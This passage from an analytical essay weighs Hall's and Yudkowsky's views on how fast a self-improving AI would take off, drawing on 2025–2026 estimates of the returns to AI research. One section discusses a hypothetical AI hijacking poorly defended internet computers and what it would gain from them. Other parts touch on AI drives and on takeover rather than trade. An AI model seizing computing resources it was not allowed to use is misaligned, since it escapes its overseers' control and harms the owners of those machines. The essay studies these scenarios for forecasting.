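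Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall, as programs that optimize their own code do, or to explode, because a gradual takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A commenter under *Hard Takeoff* objected that the bond equation has no such dividing line, since m can take any value and a small one gives slow growth. The objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had something steeper than the bond equation in mind, but it does show that someone has to estimate how strong the feedback is. Yudkowsky thought the path was too irregular for that kind of mathematics. He gives a good reason to distrust Hall's number, but he doesn't offer a better estimate.

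Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could measure a better mind in human equivalents. He argued that a thousand scientists who talk to one another are not equivalent to one scientist who has read everything they have and can connect it all, just as four chimpanzees are not equivalent to a person. If he was right, an AI could be worth far more than its computing power suggests, and Hall's calculation could not account for the difference.

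An average also hides rare discoveries. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of *Beyond AI*, Hall had considered one such discovery, a simple, universal learning algorithm. Hall's "wild card" was that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky might be right about how little computing power a mind needs. Almost any business or university computing centre could then run a mind, and a researcher who found the algorithm would have plenty of hardware for it. Hall thought Minsky was closer to the truth than most of the field believed, but expected that any AI capable of running away would still need a lot of expensive searching. The 2009 calculation doesn't account for such a discovery. Nobody could buy the algorithm until its discoverer chose to sell it or someone else found it.

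### Stolen computers and other shortcuts

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors whose planned improvements to itself would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. He guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast, which would still cut the fifty years to five.

Hall doubted that stealing computing power would help an AI much. An AI running on hijacked computers would have to keep fighting for them, and in 2009 he thought it unlikely to have more than 10% of its resources left for basic research. In the book, he put the whole internet at between 10 and 10,000 human equivalents, depending on whose estimate of the brain's power was used, and thought no single network of hijacked machines could gather 1% of that. The AI would therefore get less than 100 human equivalents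 on the high estimate and less than 0.1 on the low one, which Hall thought more realistic for computers so far apart.

But Hall judged stolen computers only by the research they could do, whereas he counted the accountant's new hardware as an improvement in itself. By that second measure, a theft that took an AI from one human equivalent to 100 would be worth about ten years of purchases, for as long as the AI could keep the machines. Yudkowsky also mentioned a legal route, in which the AI finds a service with almost unlimited demand, rents a huge amount of computing power and needs only half of it to pay the bills. That AI would make a sudden jump through trade, which is what Hall recommends.

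### Profit or power

All of this assumes that the AI, or whoever controls it, wants to grow as fast as possible in a peaceful market. Someone who wants power over others might accept slower growth to keep a technology from them. Hanson granted in "Total Tech Wars" that a group with a sudden breakthrough might refuse to cooperate and use the breakthrough to gain an overwhelming military advantage. He argued that a total war happens when people believe they are in one, and urged developers to seek profits and accept becoming interdependent. This is sensible advice, but developers may not follow it.

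Designers also can't count on an AI to trade peacefully just because its goals sound harmless. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop certain common drives, and that even those with harmless goals will need careful design to keep them from doing harm.

### Morality among trading AIs

Hall's views on safety depended on there being many AIs. The trade argument supported his claim in *Beyond AI* that it was "ludicrous" to expect one AI to take over the world by its own efforts. He still thought someone would almost certainly make a superhuman AI without a conscience, probably within two decades. But he expected about ten years to pass between the first general self-improving AIs and ones significantly more capable than people, with no single group in control.

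Over that time he hoped the AIs would become "a stable community of moral agents". The political scientist Robert Axelrod had shown in computer tournaments that cooperative players can prosper when they meet the same partners repeatedly, and Hall thought intelligent machines would understand this at least as well as people do. An AI that expects to live indefinitely also gives others a long time to catch it cheating.

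Hall expected people to keep a place in this economy through comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In his example, a skilled worker can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and a neighbour, Joe, can make one of either. The skilled worker spends eight hours making widgets, Joe spends eight hours making doohickeys, and they swap twelve widgets for eight doohickeys. Compared with making the swapped goods themselves, the skilled worker saves half an hour and Joe saves four hours.

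The example also shows how little the stronger side may gain. If dealing with Joe takes half an hour a day, the skilled worker has no reason to trade with him. Yudkowsky expected the time needed to rule out trade with people, since a mind thinking at computer speed wouldn't spend what felt like a year explaining an idea to a human. The skilled worker might also do better by taking Joe's workshop than by trading with him, and the principle of comparative advantage doesn't rule that out.

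In his 2007 review, Peter McCluskey objected that unequal rates of improvement would eventually make most of the book's ethics irrelevant. He compared the weaker side to the Neanderthals, who didn't have much chance to adapt because humans accumulated knowledge too quickly. He asked whether learning to trade with humans would have saved the Neanderthals, and thought the answer probably depended on how well they could learn.

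The 2009 trade argument answers only part of this objection, because it explains why an AI that cuts itself off should fall behind, but not why AIs that all trade should improve equally fast. If AIs start out equally capable, and one improves by 70% a year while the rest improve by 60%, it will be less than twice as capable as the others after ten years but about eleven times as capable after forty. Hall's ethics might therefore hold for the decade he described but fail later.

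### Buying, selling and withholding in 2026

AI companies now follow Hall's advice about hardware by selling their AIs' labour and buying enormous numbers of chips. The chipmaker Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). But $65.3 billion of that, or 56%, was net income, which gives Nvidia's customers a strong reason to design their own chips.

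New abilities also spread quickly. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Rivals that can build a similar mind a few months later don't need to trade pieces of one, and Yudkowsky has so far been wrong to expect improvements to stay where they were made.

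The size of the advantage from a three-month lead depends on how fast AI improves. At Hall's rate of 60% a year, the lead makes the leader about 12% better. If AI became ten times better every year, it would make the leader 78% better.

Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that the public can't use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic still plans to use each new model in its own research on making AI more capable, after an experimental wait of 14 days. It is holding the models back for safety, but its competitors still can't use them.

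A company in this position buys its chips, sells its older models and uses its newest one to help build the next. Hall's calculation doesn't cover that combination. How much the company gains from a few months of exclusive use of its best model depends on how fast AI researchers can improve AI.

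## How fast a research community of AIs would improve

In the third Foresight Institute post, Hall tried to set an upper limit on this speed with what he called a "fanciful example". The 30,000 researchers in his calculation build an AI that can do their jobs, start 30,000 copies of it and resign. Their former salaries cover the rent on the computers that run the copies.

On the first day the copies do as much research as the people did. Their output then grows because the same rent buys more computing power every year and because their research makes their own programs more efficient. Hall knew of a few studies in which software had improved at very roughly the pace of Moore's Law, so he used that rate for both hardware and software.

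### Hall's upper bound

Hardware and software each improve at a rate of 0.6 a year, for a combined rate of 1.2, so after t years the community equals N(t) = 30,000 e^(1.2t) humans. That is 11 times the original number after two years and 4.9 billion after ten, which matches Hall's "approximately 5 billion". Hall evidently compounded continuously, since compounding 60% once a year for both hardware and software would give only 363 million. The community grows by a factor of 3.3 in one year, which is an increase of 232%, though Hall gave the growth rate as approximately 300%.

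Hall also wrote that after two years each human equivalent of processing power would do 11 times as much programming as a person. By his own assumptions it would do only 3.3 times as much, because the rest of the gain comes from having more processing power.

Hall claimed that no self-improving AI could grow faster than this "given current realities". But at his own value of 0.00002 a year for each researcher, 5 billion human equivalents would improve AI at about 100,000 a year. Hall instead kept the rate for software at 0.6, which can be right only if research becomes about 160,000 times harder over the decade. Earlier in the same post, he had assumed that more minds would speed up progress.

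### Chip designers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky had already described what could happen if the rate didn't stay constant. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the 2008 post he recommended to Hall's readers, he imagined that Intel's engineers were software running on the chips they designed. He assumed that computing speed doubles every eighteen months, as experienced by the engineers. Once their chips are twice as fast, they live through the next eighteen months in nine calendar months, and the doubling after that takes four and a half. All the doublings together take 36 months. If t is calendar time, y is the time the engineers have experienced, and e^y is the speed of their computers, then dy/dt = e^y. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), goes to infinity at a finite date, C.

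Yudkowsky called this "not the tiniest bit realistic". He wanted to show the difference between engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them. He guessed that if human engineers at Intel got computers from ten years in the future, Moore's Law would hardly speed up, perhaps to a doubling every seventeen months. If engineers who run on computers got chips six doublings ahead, they would progress 64 times as fast.

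Delays would shrink as well. Yudkowsky supposed that chips might stop improving for ten years after 2020. By 2020, eight doublings would have made the engineers 256 times as fast, so ten years of their time would pass in two weeks.

A former Intel engineer, commenting under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, thought Yudkowsky had underestimated how much human engineers gain from better computers. Chip design relies so heavily on simulation that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. But the manufacturing process limits the number of transistors on a chip, and much of the physical experimentation behind that process would not speed up. Yudkowsky admitted he'd had no idea how much Intel depended on physics simulations. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's model was "extremely stark" and left out parts that even the simplest growth models usually include.

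### One formula for both views

Neither Hall nor Yudkowsky wrote down the following formula, but it covers both of their examples. Let x be the size of the community compared with the first day, so that x = N/30,000, and suppose that

dx/dt = 1.2 x^(1+f)

The number f describes how the community's size affects its growth rate. At f = 1, twice as many researchers improve themselves at twice the rate, as in Yudkowsky's model. At f = 0, research gets harder just fast enough to cancel out the effect of the extra researchers, so growth is exponential, as in Hall's model.

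| f | Growth rate when the community doubles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | doubles | infinite after 10 months |
| 0.2 | rises by 15% | infinite after about 4 years |
| 0 | stays the same | 5 billion human equivalents after 10 years |
| −0.5 | falls by 29% | 1.5 million human equivalents after 10 years, a 49-fold rise |

Physical limits would stop any real community long before it became infinite. But the table shows that Hall's 30,000 copies and his initial rate can lead to either a hard takeoff or a fairly sluggish decade, depending on f.

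Hall's case gains little from the defence that his copies replace only cognitive scientists, so human engineers would go on improving chips at the old rate. If the hardware rate stays at 0.6 a year and only software research speeds up, the formula still reaches infinity after 14 months at f = 1 and after just under six years at f = 0.2.

### Hall's reasons for expecting less

Hall doubted that real AIs would reach even his own bound. Most technologies follow an S-curve, in which exponential improvement levels off as returns diminish. Sustaining exponential improvement takes a new paradigm, which people have to find through search and experiment. They then have to give up ways of working that used to serve them well. The parts of a computer, such as processors, memory and disks, also improve at different rates, and the slowest part holds back the rest.

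This last reason is Amdahl's Law again. These obstacles are real, and if they are severe enough, f is negative. But Hall gave no numbers for them, and Amdahl's Law limits a community only while some necessary task stays slow. A commenter under the first Foresight Institute post thought Hall had misread Hanson on this. Hanson argued that nanotechnology wouldn't change everything, because it would only make production cheaper, but he thought greater intelligence would.

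Amdahl's Law is also hard to reconcile with Hall's forecast in the second Foresight Institute post. He predicts that the world economy's annual growth would rise from about 5% to at least 70% over roughly a decade. If growth rose evenly to 70%, the economy would be 22 times as large after that decade, an increase that would take more than sixty years at 5%. Another ten years at 70% would multiply output by 200. But if even 1% of the necessary work stayed at its old speed, Amdahl's Law would limit the increase to 100-fold, so Hall's gradual takeoff needs machines to do almost everything, including physical work.

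Hall had assumed that each historical jump in growth is smaller than the last, partly because a series of roughly equal jumps leads to a mathematical singularity, and he thought nature didn't work that way. Even if the whole Earth turned into uranium-235, he wrote, the explosion would follow a simple exponential, "albeit one with quite a high exponent".

### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also used uranium as an example. In a nuclear pile, each neutron leads on average to k new ones. If k is below 1 the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1 the reaction grows exponentially. In the first pile, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because a few of the neutrons came out late. With the same k and no late neutrons, the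 number would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a feedback loop depends on its delays as well as its strength.

Yudkowsky asked what the equivalent of k would be for an AI that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. He described three possibilities. In a "fizzle", each gain takes exponentially more effort, and a million copies of a genius achieve little more than one does. In a "combustion", AIs gradually take over the world's intellectual work and the economy grows faster, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, and it is close to Hall's. In an "explosion", the first AI to get large returns can quickly rewrite its software or obtain more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

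The uranium comparison supports Hall's argument only as long as k is constant. Unlike a neutron, which never gets better at splitting atoms, an AI that improves its design can get better at improving it. Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why Moore's Law should keep its old pace when minds with a billion times as much computing power were doing the engineering. Kurzweil seemed to suggest that better chips might become harder to make at the same rate as the minds improved. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match, but Hall's bound depends on a similar match.

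Yudkowsky didn't have an estimate of his own. Chips had improved faster than Intel's research spending had grown, which suggests high returns on research. But he also suspected that in many fields exponentially more research was producing about the same progress each year. He proposed that people on each side write down their return curves, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out.

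### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Researchers have since done this for AI software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) begins with a toy model in which one AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings get shorter and the number of AIs reaches infinity after eight months. Growth is exponential only if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, so Hall's claim that positive feedback loops produce exponentials is true only in that borderline case.

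Outside the toy model, Forethought measures returns with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. With hardware held constant, progress is exponential if r = 1, fizzles out if r is lower and explodes if r is higher. (In the formula above, f = 1 − 1/r.) From the past progress of several kinds of software, Forethought guessed that r is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if computing power stops growing. A second Forethought report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives a median estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating, at least at first.

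The newest estimate of r is lower. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divided the growth rate of AI's efficiency (how much work an AI does with a given amount of computing) by the growth rate of research effort. The main evidence for efficiency growth was the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, which Tadepalli pooled with three estimates from the cost of training. The pooled rate was 0.92 a year, about one and a half times Hall's 0.6 for software. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew at 0.86 a year, so r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

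The same division gives an r of 0.5 for Hall's example, where the community grows at 1.2 a year and its software improves at 0.6. With returns that low, software progress would slow down if hardware did not improve, but in Hall's example cheaper hardware keeps adding researchers, which holds the growth rate steady. Hall's stated upper bound therefore assumes returns near the bottom of the ranges that Forethought and Tadepalli give.

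Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates of r, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Differences of this size lead to very different outcomes. Suppose hardware is constant and software starts improving at Hall's rate of 0.6 a year. At r = 1.89 the formula reaches infinity in three and a half years, at 1.2 in ten years and at 1.07 in about 25. At 0.83 it never does, and software improves 50-fold in the first ten years.

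The starting speed matters as much as r. Hall's copies begin by matching the people they replace, but a company that automates its research could begin with far more AIs than it has staff. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AIs reach that level at today's running costs. These companies now employ thousands of people. Forethought's second report estimates that full automation would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. At r = 1.2, starting eight times as fast would cut the ten years to fifteen months.

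A large number of AIs may still be a poor substitute for a few good ones. Tadepalli points out that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model avoids this by requiring AIs both to become more efficient at the research tasks they can already do and to keep taking over tasks that only people can do. The slower of these two kinds of progress limits the overall pace, much as Hall said the slowest component does. The estimated return on the second kind is 3.45, well above 1, although its interval also extends below 1. Both kinds were fast enough for an explosion in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are too noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research.

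### Computing power and training time

All of these estimates come from years in which AI companies were buying more and more computers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to hardware. A thousand times as many researchers would achieve much less if they had to share the same machines for their experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily extra thinking can replace extra computing in AI research. In their main model, it replaces computing easily, and an intelligence explosion could happen on existing hardware. Their second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, and there extra thinking can hardly replace computing at all. The data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on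 how large experiments need to be.

Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, which suggests that small experiments can be enough for AI research. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations that help mainly at large scale. AIs with a fixed supply of computers would struggle to find more of these.

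Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can last three months or more, a delay that would slow AI improvement much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile. Developers can shorten the delay by improving an existing model, or by using gains in efficiency to train the next one faster. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain could make a training run a third as long and the model ten times as large. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one. Still, the delay is a strong reason to doubt the fastest version of Yudkowsky's forecast. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, few people still find an overnight takeoff plausible, though one that takes months remains possible.

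AIs could also work on the hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which AIs do the research of chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and then run on the better chips. Yudkowsky imagined something similar in 2008. Forethought's historical estimate of r for computing hardware is about 7, though it may be too high. If AI labour could replace all of chip companies' research spending, f would be 0.86, close to the 1 in Yudkowsky's model. It can't, because some of that spending pays for physical experiments, and factories take time to make new designs.

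### Acceleration so far

AI companies have automated research quickly in 2026. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. They conclude that productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close.

Progress in AI has also sped up. METR measures how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. According to the figures Tadepalli uses, this time doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days if the count starts in 2023. About 46% of the growth came from better software and the rest from more computing power, so most of this trend is not self-improvement.

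Ho and Whitfill (2025) report in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that some experts expect several years of progress in a single year, while others think harder problems or scarce computing power will block the feedback. An experiment could directly test what Whitfill and Wu had to infer from company records by giving researchers different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress.

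Hall preferred to measure the takeoff by the growth of the world economy, and by that measure it has hardly begun. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how much the boom in data centres had raised GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on them exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of that went on imports, so it raised GDP by only 0.3%. The accompanying rise in share prices brought the total effect to 0.6%.

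Those figures cover only the extra spending. Hall's forecast was about AI making work more productive, and Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion from evidence up to June. It found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has older causes.

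Hall's forecast window runs into the 2040s, so slow economic growth in 2026 doesn't contradict it. Slow growth isn't good evidence against a fast takeoff either, because AI companies use their newest systems on their own research first, and that research could become many times faster before the change showed up in GDP.
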